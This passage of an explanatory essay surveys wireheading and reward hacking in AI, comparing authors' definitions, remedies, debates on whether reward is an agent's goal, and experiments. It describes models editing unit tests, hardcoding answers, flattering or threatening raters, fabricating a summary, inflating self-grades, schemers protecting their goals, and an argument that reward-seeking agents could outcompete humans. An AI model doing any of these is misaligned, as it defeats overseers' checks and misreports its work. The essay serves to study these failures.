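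The separation makes more sense as a description of their software, which has a detector for each kind of reward hacking. The reward tampering detector checks for odd statistics in the rewards, such as sudden jumps. The wireheading detector uses checksums and records of system calls to catch unauthorised access to the code that computes reward. A single act could set off both. Reward tampering and wireheading were rare in the 2,156 training episodes that experts labelled, and three other kinds made up about 90 per cent of the hacking. It would mean little to say which of the two was rarer, because their definitions overlap so much.

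The rats can also be classified in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues list them as an example of reward function tampering, but they class the delusion box, which Hibbard called "a precise analogy" to the rats' situation, as input tampering. Gao's examples of tampering with the signal include drugs that act like dopamine. Because a rat's brain has no labelled reward function, each author can find his own version of the problem in it.

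### Seven cases

The first four cases below are already familiar. In the fifth, a chatbot is rewarded according to people's ratings and learns to flatter the raters. In the sixth, a language model earns a point when the software it writes passes its unit tests, small programs that check whether each piece works, so it edits the tests to accept anything. In the last, which Africa and Ting studied, a model answers a question, grades its own answer, and receives that grade as its reward.

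An asterisk means that the authors discuss the case or a very similar one. The other entries apply the authors' definitions to cases they did not discuss.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | Armstrong | Everitt and colleagues | Africa and Ting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter under the rug | Other reward hacking* | Specification gaming | Unclear | Gaming or input tampering | Other reward hacking |
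| Covered camera | Other reward hacking* | Wireheading* | Wireheading | Input tampering* | Wireheading |
| Overwritten score | Wireheading* | Wireheading* | Wireheading* | Function tampering ("wireheading")* | Wireheading |
| Circling boat | Other reward hacking | Specification gaming* | Probably not wireheading* | Gaming | Other reward hacking |
| Flattered rater | Probably wireheading | No clear place | Wireheading | Feedback tampering, if ratings train the function | Unclear |
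| Edited unit tests | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | Function tampering | Wireheading |
| Inflated self-grade | Unclear | Specification gaming | Wireheading | Gaming or input tampering | Wireheading* |

Hiding litter under the rug is hard to classify. Most people would call it gaming, because the robot has only moved some litter. It is also close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by input tampering, because the litter is still in the office but no longer shows in the camera's picture. Putting litter in a bin hides it from the camera too, but we don't call that tampering because the designers want the litter to go there.

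A model that inflates its grade for its own work is classified differently under the two definitions. Majha and colleagues should count this as gaming, because the model doesn't break into anything. The people who trained it tied its reward to that grade, and a model with no access to its own internals would inflate the grade just the same. Under Armstrong's definition, it should count as wireheading, because the grade no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

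The distinction is hardest to draw when a human rates the system. Amodei and colleagues discuss coercion of the rater under wireheading, and Armstrong's list includes threats. Threatening a rater looks like tampering, because the rater knows that the rating is false. Winning high marks with a confident wrong answer looks like gaming, since the rater may be judging as carefully as ever. Flattery is somewhere between the two, because the rater gives a sincere rating but the flattery has distorted their judgement.

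Everitt and colleagues would classify flattery differently depending on how the ratings are used. If the ratings train a separate reward function, flattery corrupts the feedback, which is a form of function tampering. If the rating itself is the reward, the rater is in effect the reward function, and the chatbot might be changing either the rater's standards or the rater's impression of the answer. Everitt and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". They say that if this is true, and if the algorithms' task was to serve useful content, present-day systems are already tampering with their reward process.

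The diagrams by Majha and colleagues have no obvious place for the rater, since the person in them programs the reward function before the agent starts and plays no further part. Africa and Ting give a related example of a robot hand that learned to put itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. They call this reward hacking, although the hand had surely interfered with the camera's view.

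### Which distinctions change the remedy

A reader of Armstrong's essay asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, since the fix for both is a reward function that matches the real goal. Another reader answered that different failures might need different fixes. Africa and Ting agree, saying that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

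The boat fits their account. Its designers could instead give points for progress around the course. Protecting the score would not help, because the program never tampered with it. Making the program judge its plans by its current reward function would not help either, because that function already gives circling a high reward.

Majha and colleagues stress that an agent may hijack its reward signal even if the designers have specified the reward function perfectly, so correcting the function is not enough to stop an agent from overwriting its score. The designers can instead protect the memory that holds the score, or change the training objective so that the agent judges plans by its current reward function.

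Capping reward, one of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggest, helps only a little here. If the cleaning robot's learning algorithm accepts at most one point per step, overwriting the score earns the robot 99 points for the day instead of any number it chooses, which is still more than the 60 it would get for binning the litter. Amodei and colleagues also note that a cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes.

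The designers could keep the robot from covering its camera by putting the camera out of reach. They could also improve the specification by giving no reward for a black picture, though the robot might then hold up a photograph instead. Everitt and colleagues show that, in principle, a reward function with access to everything the agent had done and observed could give reward only while the agent kept to the right course of action. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who knew the right action at every step could usually just program the robot to take it.

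The same method fails when the agent can replace the reward function, because the old function cannot penalise anything once a new one is in place. This is a good reason to keep Everitt's two kinds of tampering apart, since a good enough specification can, at least in theory, deal with false inputs but not with its own replacement.

Some of Gao's readers disagreed about whether one change to the training objective would deal with all forms of tampering. One thought it would, because an agent that judged its plans by its current values would reject every form. Another replied that if those values already favoured tampering, the agent would tamper, perhaps to stop training from changing them. He suspected that an agent whose values came from a language model might rate highly a plan to type a command and then feel amazingly good.

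If a model edits the tests that score its code, the designers can use a copy of the tests that it cannot change. The model might then write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. Protecting the files does not prevent this, so the designers would need more tests, or secret ones. Separate words for the two failures are useful because both show up only as passed tests, yet they need different fixes.

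When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, the obvious fix is to use an outside score instead. That one change both improves the reward function and takes the reward signal out of the model's control. In Africa and Ting's experiment, it reduced the grade inflation but did not end all overconfidence.

Engineers can't isolate a human rater from the agent, because the rater has to see its work. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a reward function in advance and then freezing it, so that the agent has nobody to influence while it learns, but people can then no longer correct the function. In their discussion of oversight, they also contrast an easily collected signal, such as whether the user seems happy, with the verdict of someone who has spent hours examining the result. A thorough examination should catch a good deal of flattery and most confident mistakes. It wouldn't help a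 rater whom the agent had threatened, so an engineer would still need to know how the agent got its high marks.

### Where the task ends

All of these classifications need somebody to decide which part of the world is the task and which part measures it. Everitt and colleagues state that the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem does not determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. In their grid, certain squares reverse the rewards for rocks and diamonds. In an ordinary game, the same squares could be power-ups that change what each object is worth, and a player who stepped on one would be playing well. The moves and points would be identical, so stepping on the squares is tampering only because the designers said that they stand for the reward function.

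Africa and Ting's formal model has a similar gap. They call an action task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world. But a cloth over a camera lens is also part of the world, and if we count it as part of the state, covering the camera is task-focused. To call it wireheading, we have to treat the cloth as part of the camera. Majha and colleagues admit that it is difficult to choose where the state ends and the observation begins. They settle for a loose rule that an observation is whatever part of the world directly affects the agent's sensors.

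Armstrong makes the strongest version of this claim, writing that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". In his example, two AIs compete for the highest score in a game. If their owners don't care how the score comes about, an AI that seizes control of the scoring is doing what they wanted. In a discussion of the same idea, Everitt asked whether this was like how agency and intelligence depend on the stance we take towards a system, and Armstrong agreed that it was, to some extent.

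It would follow that nobody can find wireheading by inspecting a machine alone, but that does not make the term arbitrary. Whether someone has stolen a bicycle depends on who owns it, which examining the bicycle will not reveal, yet courts can still establish theft. Similarly, if the designers of a coding model decide before training that the test files are there to measure its work and that it must not change them, then whether it changed them is a question of fact. The conditions that Everitt and colleagues attach to a reward function set this kind of standard.

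The objection is more serious when the designers have not decided what they want. A programmer who asks a model to make failing tests pass may not have considered that the tests could be wrong. If they are, editing them may be the right thing to do. The same uncertainty often arises with the flattered rater. If a company wants its customers to enjoy talking to a chatbot, flattering them may be what it asked for. But if it wants them to get good advice and uses their enjoyment to measure that, flattery makes that measure unreliable. Many companies probably want both and have never said which matters more.

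## Whether reward is the agent's goal

Designers can establish that a coding model edited its tests without knowing what goal it was pursuing. But they need to know the goal to predict what the model will do next, and people who work on AI disagree on the basic question of whether an agent's goal is reward.

On one reading, a trained agent aims at reward. It has some idea of its score, predicts which actions will raise it, and chooses those. On the other reading, reward only shaped the agent during training, by making some behaviour more likely. The agent may have come out of training with aims that concern litter or chess, or with only a set of habits.

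The classic argument for wireheading depends on the first reading, because it starts from the premise that the agent plans its actions to get as much future reward signal as it can. Suppose the cleaning robot can reach its camera and knows that putting a cloth over the lens would earn it more reward than cleaning. If its goal is to get litter into the bin, it still has no reason to cover the lens.

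### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner set out the second reading in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He had done his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he says he used to believe the first reading. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly.

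His argument starts from credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which earlier decisions led to a reward. In his example, you go for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that the pizza shop is close, that it will be fun to see your friends, that a slice near your mouth is for biting. None of these thoughts is about reward, so you become more likely to go out for pizza but no more likely to care about reward itself.

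The next premise is that reward can strengthen reward-directed thinking only where some already exists. If you had gone to the shop thinking about how the pizza would set off your reward circuits, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought. With enough repetition, you might come to eat for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but he thinks a robot in early training is unlikely to take it, because its thoughts, or their equivalent, will be about trash and bins. One could ask why the robot wouldn't think "if this leads to reward, do it". Turner answers that if it were working in a blue room, one could equally ask why it doesn't think "if this leads to a blue wall, do it".

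The blue wall is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it no longer predicts anything once the robot moves to a green room, while reward accompanies success in every room. Turner partly concedes this. He accepts that if an agent trains on many different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, every task might strengthen reward-directed thinking, while each task-specific skill would be strengthened only by its own task. But he replies that the same training also strengthens simply doing the tasks.

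Turner believes the word "reward" is part of the trouble because it sounds like something anyone would want, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and one day the robot works out what the button does. If the robot presses the button itself, it will only become more inclined to press the button. Turner asks why a robot that cares about trash would want that. The new name is loaded too, because it sounds like something nobody would want. But the renaming does show that "the agent will want its reward" is a claim about the agent and needs an argument.

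Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, had remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement-learning agents made plans to maximise future reward. Turner thinks many of these experts actually believe that agents do this, and that textbooks teach it.

Turner's last premise, which Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already argued, is that an intelligent agent that wants trash put away will predict the effects of pressing the reward button, judge them by whether trash gets put away, and leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people who know about wireheading don't want it for the same reason: they have learned to care about things like dogs, and would stop caring about them if they wireheaded.

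People are awkward evidence for this, though, because no clinic offers the operation to healthy customers, and plenty of people take drugs that do something similar. Turner remarks in a footnote that if you offered people the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza, or the pizza without the pleasure, most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He expects intelligent machines, like people, to have some secondary interest in reward, but he denies that it would be their main motive. He concludes that wireheading was never a likely outcome for trained agents, unless someone can explain how thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate their other thoughts.

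### An action the agent never tried

The arithmetic of learning supports part of this. REINFORCE is one of the simplest of the algorithms that Turner had in mind. After each attempt at a task, it changes the policy's settings θ by

Δθ = α Σ G_t ∇ log π(A_t | S_t)

Here G_t is the total reward from step *t* onwards, as before, and π(A_t | S_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. ∇ log π is the change in the settings that would make that action more likely, and α is a small number that keeps each change modest. The sum has one term for every action the agent took. If the cleaning robot never covered its camera, the sum has no term for that action, and the reward the robot could have earned that way does not appear in the calculation.

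The easier the trick is, the more likely an AI is to stumble on it. If an untrained robot would cover its camera by accident once in a million steps, and it trains for 10,000 steps, the chance that it ever does so is about 1 per cent. Osei's simulated robot could hide dirt with a single action, and it soon learned to. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents keep addictive drugs away from young children.

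Textbook theorems that certain algorithms always end up with the policy that earns the most reward seem to contradict Turner. He considers one such algorithm, value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If an enormously rewarding drug existed on the far side of the world, its value would spread back step by step until you set off to get it. But the proof requires that the high value first get into the table. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so nobody will train one that way.

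An action the agent has never tried can still become likely, because a neural network uses the same settings for many situations, and a change that strengthens one action can strengthen others that resemble it. A robot that has learned to push litter under rugs, behind curtains and into drawers might cover a lens with a cloth the first time it has one. Turner has also revised the claim. In November 2022 he withdrew a statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, which is not true of these algorithms in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" methods, in which the agent learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen.

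### Agents that plan

His critics say that note concedes a lot. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves its play by searching ahead for lines that win. People also plan, at least when a decision matters, and any machine capable enough to worry about presumably will too. If the essay leaves all of these out, it may be right only about systems that nobody worries about.

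Gwern is right up to a point, but an agent can plan for reward without trying to wirehead. AlphaZero's search scores possible board positions with a neural network that estimates who will win. Its model of the world includes pieces and squares, but no computer memory where a result could be altered. In this respect it is like Omohundro's chess machine, whose goal was to win games rather than raise a counter. Whether a planner would take control of its reward signal depends on what its model of the world includes and what it treats as reward.

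Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne addressed this question in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent does not know its goal in advance and must infer it from the rewards it observes. They imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. From the agent's perspective, reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit every observation as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens, the first explanation predicts a reward equal to the number on the box, while the second predicts a reward of 1.

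The cleaning robot is in the same position. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent probability to reward coming from a clean floor, and 10 per cent to reward coming from a clean picture. Honest work fits both, so a lifetime of it would leave the odds at nine to one. But the robot can hang up the cloth and see what happens. If the floor is what counts, it loses two steps, one to put the cloth up and one to take it down, which costs 1.4 points at its usual rate of 0.7 a step. If the picture is what counts, it gains an extra 0.3 on every step from then on. With N steps left, the experiment is worth

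0.1 × 0.3N − 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.03N − 1.26

This is positive when more than 42 steps remain. The experiment has only one possible outcome, because the program actually scores the picture.

The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen and his co-authors state openly:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its world works.
- It understands what it could gain or lose by learning more, and acts sensibly on that.
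- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers want it to believe.
- An experiment to tell the explanations apart would cost it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The last two extend the argument from a cloth over a lens to a much more serious harm. An agent that has seized its reward still has reason to make it more secure, and there is nearly always another precaution to take. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the expected result, in which the agent outcompetes people for resources such as energy and leaves none for growing food. Ring and Orseau's agent guarded its own code for the same reason, on a smaller scale.

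The third assumption needs the most scrutiny. Everitt and Hutter encountered the same ambiguity and suggested that designers give the unwanted explanation a tiny probability at the start. For the robot, cutting that probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the experiment worthwhile only if more than about 460 steps remain. This would stop a robot on a short shift, but not one that plans far enough ahead.

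Turner disputes the assumption that an agent treats reward as evidence about its goal. His trash robot does not study its past rewards to work out what it should want, because training has already made it want trash in cans. He agrees that AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser from which Hutter started, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", but he does not believe that trained systems get closer to AIXI as they improve. Neither he nor Cohen, Hutter and Osborne prove whether they do. The argument made by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is strong for any machine that treats reward as evidence about its goal, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces such a machine.

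Cohen and his co-authors also discuss ways to avoid this problem, though they have concerns about all of them, and each gives up some feature of the ideal agent. Designers could build an agent that plans over too short a period for elaborate schemes to succeed, or one that imitates people instead of planning for reward. An agent could also pick at random from the better actions a person might plausibly take, which makes an extreme plan unlikely. It could be averse to risk, or it could infer what people want from their behaviour.

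### Why training might select for reward-seekers

Another argument for the first reading does not assume an ideal agent. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out that the people who grade an AI make mistakes. Sometimes a model that admits its program doesn't work will get a lower grade than one that hides the fault. A model that always does what its designers intended will therefore score lower than one that works out what the grader will like. Cotra called this second strategy playing the training game. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later examined why a model might play it. Some models might want reward on the current episode, meaning the stretch of activity that one reward covers. Others, which he called schemers, might want the reward only as a means to some longer-term end, such as getting through training with their own goals intact.

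Turner's essay answers a simple version of this argument. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but the animals it produced want food, sex and company, so selecting for something doesn't always produce a creature that aims at it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that head for red things just as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward.

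Cotra's argument still holds, because it concerns cases where the reward doesn't match the intended task. In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 tasks and the grader misjudges 50 of them. A model that always does the intended thing can score 950, while one that aims at the grader's approval can score 1,000. So could a third model that does the intended thing on most tasks but has learned a separate trick for each of the grader's mistakes. Training would favor the second model over the first, but nothing so far would make it favor the second over the third.

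Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that training may favour a simple goal that applies everywhere, because a pattern of thought that is useful in every task gets strengthened more often. This would favour the second model over the third. It would also favour the second model over a schemer, which has to remind itself why it wants the reward. Training never makes use of that extra step, so it may disappear.

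A simple goal such as "score well" simplifies a model only slightly, because the model still has to know how to debug a program or write a sonnet, and the goal is a very small part of that knowledge. Having a general aim helps mainly in unfamiliar tasks, where previously learned tricks don't work and the model can use the aim to work out what the particular grader is looking for. The argument from simplicity therefore gets stronger as training gets more varied. Redwood Research claims only that the argument is plausible, and notes that developers have techniques that might let a well-meaning model score just as highly.

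The same reasoning applies to goals other than reward. Redwood uses "fitness-seeker" for any AI that wants whatever gets it selected, or something very close to that. One kind wants high reward on the episode. Another cares only about the return from its current action, which might make it safer, because it is hard to take over the world in one action. A third wants to be the model the company deploys, and would give up reward to achieve that.

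Only some reward-seekers would wirehead. A model whose goal is a high value for the actual number used in its training would overwrite that number if a bug allowed it, even if its tests failed and the log recorded a low score. Redwood also counts models as reward-seekers if their goal is to perform well by the criteria of their training. Such a model might have no reason to overwrite the number, just as a vain student might want to come top of the class but have no interest in forging the certificate.

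### Byrnes and the brain

Byrnes's position lies between the two camps. In the kind of agent he studies, one part learns a model of the world more or less from scratch, and another part, mostly innate, sends out reward. Each reward attaches some value to the ideas that were active at the time, and the agent is drawn to plans full of ideas that have gained value this way. This is close to Turner's pizza example. But the agent can also form the idea of "my reward signal", and value can attach to that idea like any other. Byrnes therefore considers wireheading possible in such an agent but not inevitable. Similarly, a person can know that heroin feels wonderful and have no wish to try it, but may feel very differently after the first dose.

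He is gloomier than Turner about what human behavior implies for AI. Turner is reassured that people, who also learn from reward, come to care about dogs. But that may depend less on learning from reward in general than on the particular rewards that human brains produce. In the discussion under *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), the essay's author argues that people respond to the pressure of reward in every waking second, but that this pressure comes from innate drives, above all social ones, and cites sociopaths who grew up in loving families. If that is right, a machine rewarded only for passing tests has no equivalent of those drives, and we can infer little about it from the decency of most people.

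### How the positions have moved

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have absorbed the stereotype of the clever AI that is always after reward. He had been picturing a robot that starts out knowing nothing about reward and learns about it only after it has come to care about other things. A language model has read about reward, and about machines that chase it, before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore start with the thoughts about reward that his argument required it to lack, and training could strengthen them. Turner also suspects that it would be easy to produce a reward-seeker on purpose, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one by itself.

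He rejects the suggestion that reward hacking by recent models has proved him wrong. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of doing the calculation has found an unintended way to pass the tests. This is specification gaming, and a model can do it without having the reward signal as its goal. He again blames the word "reward", which makes specification gaming sound the same as pursuing the reward signal.

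On the other side, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) widens the idea of a reward-seeker to any model whose behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The definition deliberately includes models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner's definition is much narrower. A model that shapes every answer to suit the grader but would never touch its reward signal is a reward-seeker under the broader definition, but it is not a counterexample to Turner's claim. In some of the dispute, then, the two sides are now making different claims that could both be true.

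People who expect AIs to seek reward now disagree about which kind of reward-seeker to expect. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders and Alex think reinforcement learning favours models that want reward on the current episode, and judge these the most likely. They think there is a moderate chance of models that look further ahead and cooperate with training so that it won't change their goals. Carlsmith had earlier judged the first kind much less alarming than schemers, and had even considered whether developers should create them deliberately.

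The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes (a tirade)*, instead distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward. He imagines a model trained in sealed-off test computers that all had the same security hole. It might learn to break out of test computers, or it might learn to type one particular command at the start of every job, even on machines where the command does nothing. The two models would have looked identical in training. He suspects that today's models do pursue reward when a task looks like an exam, and otherwise show only the reflexes. A researcher on the Højmark study objected in the comments that nostalgebraist relied too heavily on his own experience as a user. They agreed that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but disagreed about how far that carries over into everyday use.

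If he is right about the exams, it may be a mistake to ask whether reward is *the* goal of a model. The same model could seek reward on a benchmark but help someone design software without considering reward.

### Both sides can claim the rat

Olds's rats are weaker evidence for reward as a goal than they appear. They ran through a maze and crossed an electrified grid to get to the current, but the current had also trained them to do this, and each rat first received it by accident or from the experimenter. In Turner's terms, they are infants who found the cocaine in the crib. They came across the tampering action before they could have understood it, and reinforcement then led them to repeat it.

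The two readings are especially hard to separate in a rat because the pedal delivered nothing but current. The cleaning robot's reward goes along with clean floors, so we can ask whether the robot has come to care about the floors or the number. For the rats, the only obvious alternative to the current was the pedal itself, and they lost interest in the pedal soon after the current stopped. So it seems fair to say that they pressed for the current, but that doesn't mean they wanted a learning signal. A castrated rat that lost interest as it lost its male hormone, for example, had presumably been after something more like sex.

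The rat experiments also provide no evidence about the classic argument's central case, in which an agent pursues a reward it has never had.

In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the name "wirehead fallacy" to the belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind must value pleasure above everything else. Turner criticizes a similar belief, that anything trained by reward must want reward. Both beliefs mistake a signal inside the system for the system's goal. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI whose makers write its goals directly, so he could reply that they need not include anything like pleasure. That reply doesn't work for a trained system, because its makers don't write its goals and have to find out what the training produced. Turner says he wrote his essay partly to counter a 2022 argument of Yudkowsky's, which in Turner's view assumed that training by reward yields an agent that wants reward.

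Cotra argues that imperfect grading gives an advantage to minds whose goal is reward, not that every trained mind must have that goal. Calling something a fallacy shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically, so answering Cotra's argument requires examining the grading.

### What would tell the readings apart

Psychologists can test whether a rat presses a lever from habit or for the food. They train it to press, then make it dislike the food while it is away from the lever, and then return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If the rat presses less from the start, it had been pressing for the food, but if it presses as much as before, it was following a habit. This procedure changes what the rat thinks of the food without giving it a chance to relearn the action.

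Højmark and colleagues do something similar to language models. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, written to look like news stories, textbooks and academic papers. One set of documents implies that graders reward some harmless feature *f* of computer code, while another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. Then they measure how often each copy produces *f*:

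grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader likes it and the developer doesn't − rate of *f* when the developer likes it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the feature 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The test includes an opposing authority because a model that merely picked up the habit from its training text, or treated the grader's preference as universal, would otherwise look like a reward-seeker. A fixed habit should give a gap near zero. In the models tested, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning.

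This is good evidence that a model tracks the grader, but it can't show why. To find out, researchers would need to give the model choices in which different motives lead to different actions. Redwood suggests "honest tests," in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed-off system and watch what it does. The table shows what four kinds of agent should do in such cases if each has a single motive.

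| Test | Habit from training | Wants the task done | Wants reward on the episode | Wants to stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the grader now likes the opposite | Carries on as before | Carries on with the task | Switches | Switches, if grades decide which model stays |
| It must choose between reward and a finished task | Does whatever it usually did | Finishes the task | Takes the reward | Picks what the developers would approve of |
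| It sees a new way to take over its reward signal | Ignores it | Ignores it, or takes over to protect its aims | Uses it | Uses it only if this helps it stay |
| It gets an honest offer of control | Nothing consistent | Leaves the reward alone or stops its own training | Sets the reward to maximum | Behaves impeccably |

The bottom row is less useful than it appears. The agent that wants to stay in use and a schemer will both pass an honest test. A reward-seeker may pass too, if it doesn't believe the offer and expects the developers to penalise it. If the developers train against failures, they may teach it not to believe them. They therefore learn a lot from a model that seizes its reward but rather little from one that declines.

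Even seizing control of the reward signal wouldn't prove that reward is an AI's goal. Quintin Pope, who worked out many of these ideas with Turner, pointed out that an AI with quite different values would probably want control of the reward button too, to stop anyone using it to change those values. Developers would have to see whether the AI then increased its own reward, as a reward-seeker would, or only kept others from using the button.

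A model's own account of its reasoning is limited evidence of whether reward is its goal. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase only to mean doing well, or it may be repeating descriptions of how AIs think from its training data.

Turner has said he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that chooses a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and that tries to influence the signal itself. The system would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward and no examples of doing so. He has made a separate prediction about whether the result would hold up in a model trained on no text about AI, because a model trained on stories about AI might only be acting one out.

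## What experiments with trained agents have shown

Turner asked for an example of a trained system that gives up the task to get reward and tries to influence the reward signal. Most experimental findings fall short of that. Experimenters have plenty of evidence that trained systems cheat on tests, and some that a few systems alter the scorer, but their results do not show that any system wants a high score for its own sake.

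The word "wireheading" appears mainly in small experiments designed to test the idea. People who study large commercial models more often write about reward hacking, specification gaming or reward-seeking.

### Passing without doing the work

In *NetHack*, a 1987 computer game, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find a character in the game called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, better than any previous result. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers then found that it was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changes appearance at each step, and often one eventually looks like the Oracle. The reward function checked only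 whether the Oracle's image was next to the agent, so a hallucinated Oracle counted as a success.

An agent that earns reward by taking a drug sounds like a science-fiction wirehead, though Dharna and colleagues call it reward hacking. It also resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the mould changes what the agent observes but not the reward function. The agent need not have understood any of this. It ate a mould, reward eventually followed, and the learning algorithm made eating moulds more likely. Earlier agents in the same game had not learned to do this. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more, since they had also rewarded it for whatever a language model judged to be progress.

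Language models do similar things in office work. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. According to the prompt, a program would check loosely that every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Another setting tested whether a model that had to give each customer a link for rating the conversation would withhold it more often from a rude customer than from a friendly one.

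Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 cheated most, and two of Anthropic's Claude models cheated least. They also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model was a version of the other with further training, which included reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming. The version with further training cheated more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. (A rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent.) The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

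Part of that rise may come from greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough into a task to cheat. It is also unclear whether the later models were repeating tricks that had earned them reward in training or had learned a style of reasoning that leads to cheating. Telling a model not to use the specific trick reduced cheating in nearly every model but did not end it. In real use, people would rarely know in advance which trick to forbid.

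In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI models had cheated on realistic programming tasks. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the report dealt mainly with OpenAI's o3 model, and METR released only three of the tasks.

These models were not learning during the tests, so they had no reward signal to take control of. When Claude read the scoring program, it used what it found to write an answer that would pass, but it did not change the program.

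### Rewards within the agent's reach

Africa and Ting made cheating much easier by letting a model's own grade be its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

- Control: the model gave no grade, and an outside score was its reward.
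- Honest: the model graded its own answer, but the outside score was still its reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was its reward.

The models saw the same grading prompt in the last two conditions, so any difference between those conditions should come from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting had also proved a lemma about such cases. If one action always brings the maximum reward, and honest work brings less on average, the best policy takes that action every time, however patient the agent is.

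Llama's results on summaries largely matched the lemma's prediction. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside score for its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. When the grade was the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

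In the Honest condition, where inflating a grade earned nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so only about 0.37 of the 0.92 seems to come from the incentive. Africa and Ting treat the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence, but the outside score may be partly responsible, because it measured wording overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score badly on that. On arithmetic and film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too harshly.

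Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and good grades as two sources of reward. That can't be quite right for this condition, because correct sums earned no reward. More probably, Mistral could already add, and nothing in the reward trained it to stop answering correctly.

Africa and Ting call the behavior they observed wireheading, and it meets their definition. The behavior did not require a plan, because they trained the models with REINFORCE. When a model sometimes gave itself top marks, it got more reward and became more likely to do so again. They also point out that their models were small and that raising a grade is a very simple form of cheating.

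In the lemma, cheating earns the most reward. Metoyer gave agents a way to tamper in a setting where doing the task earned more reward, and the agents still failed at the task.

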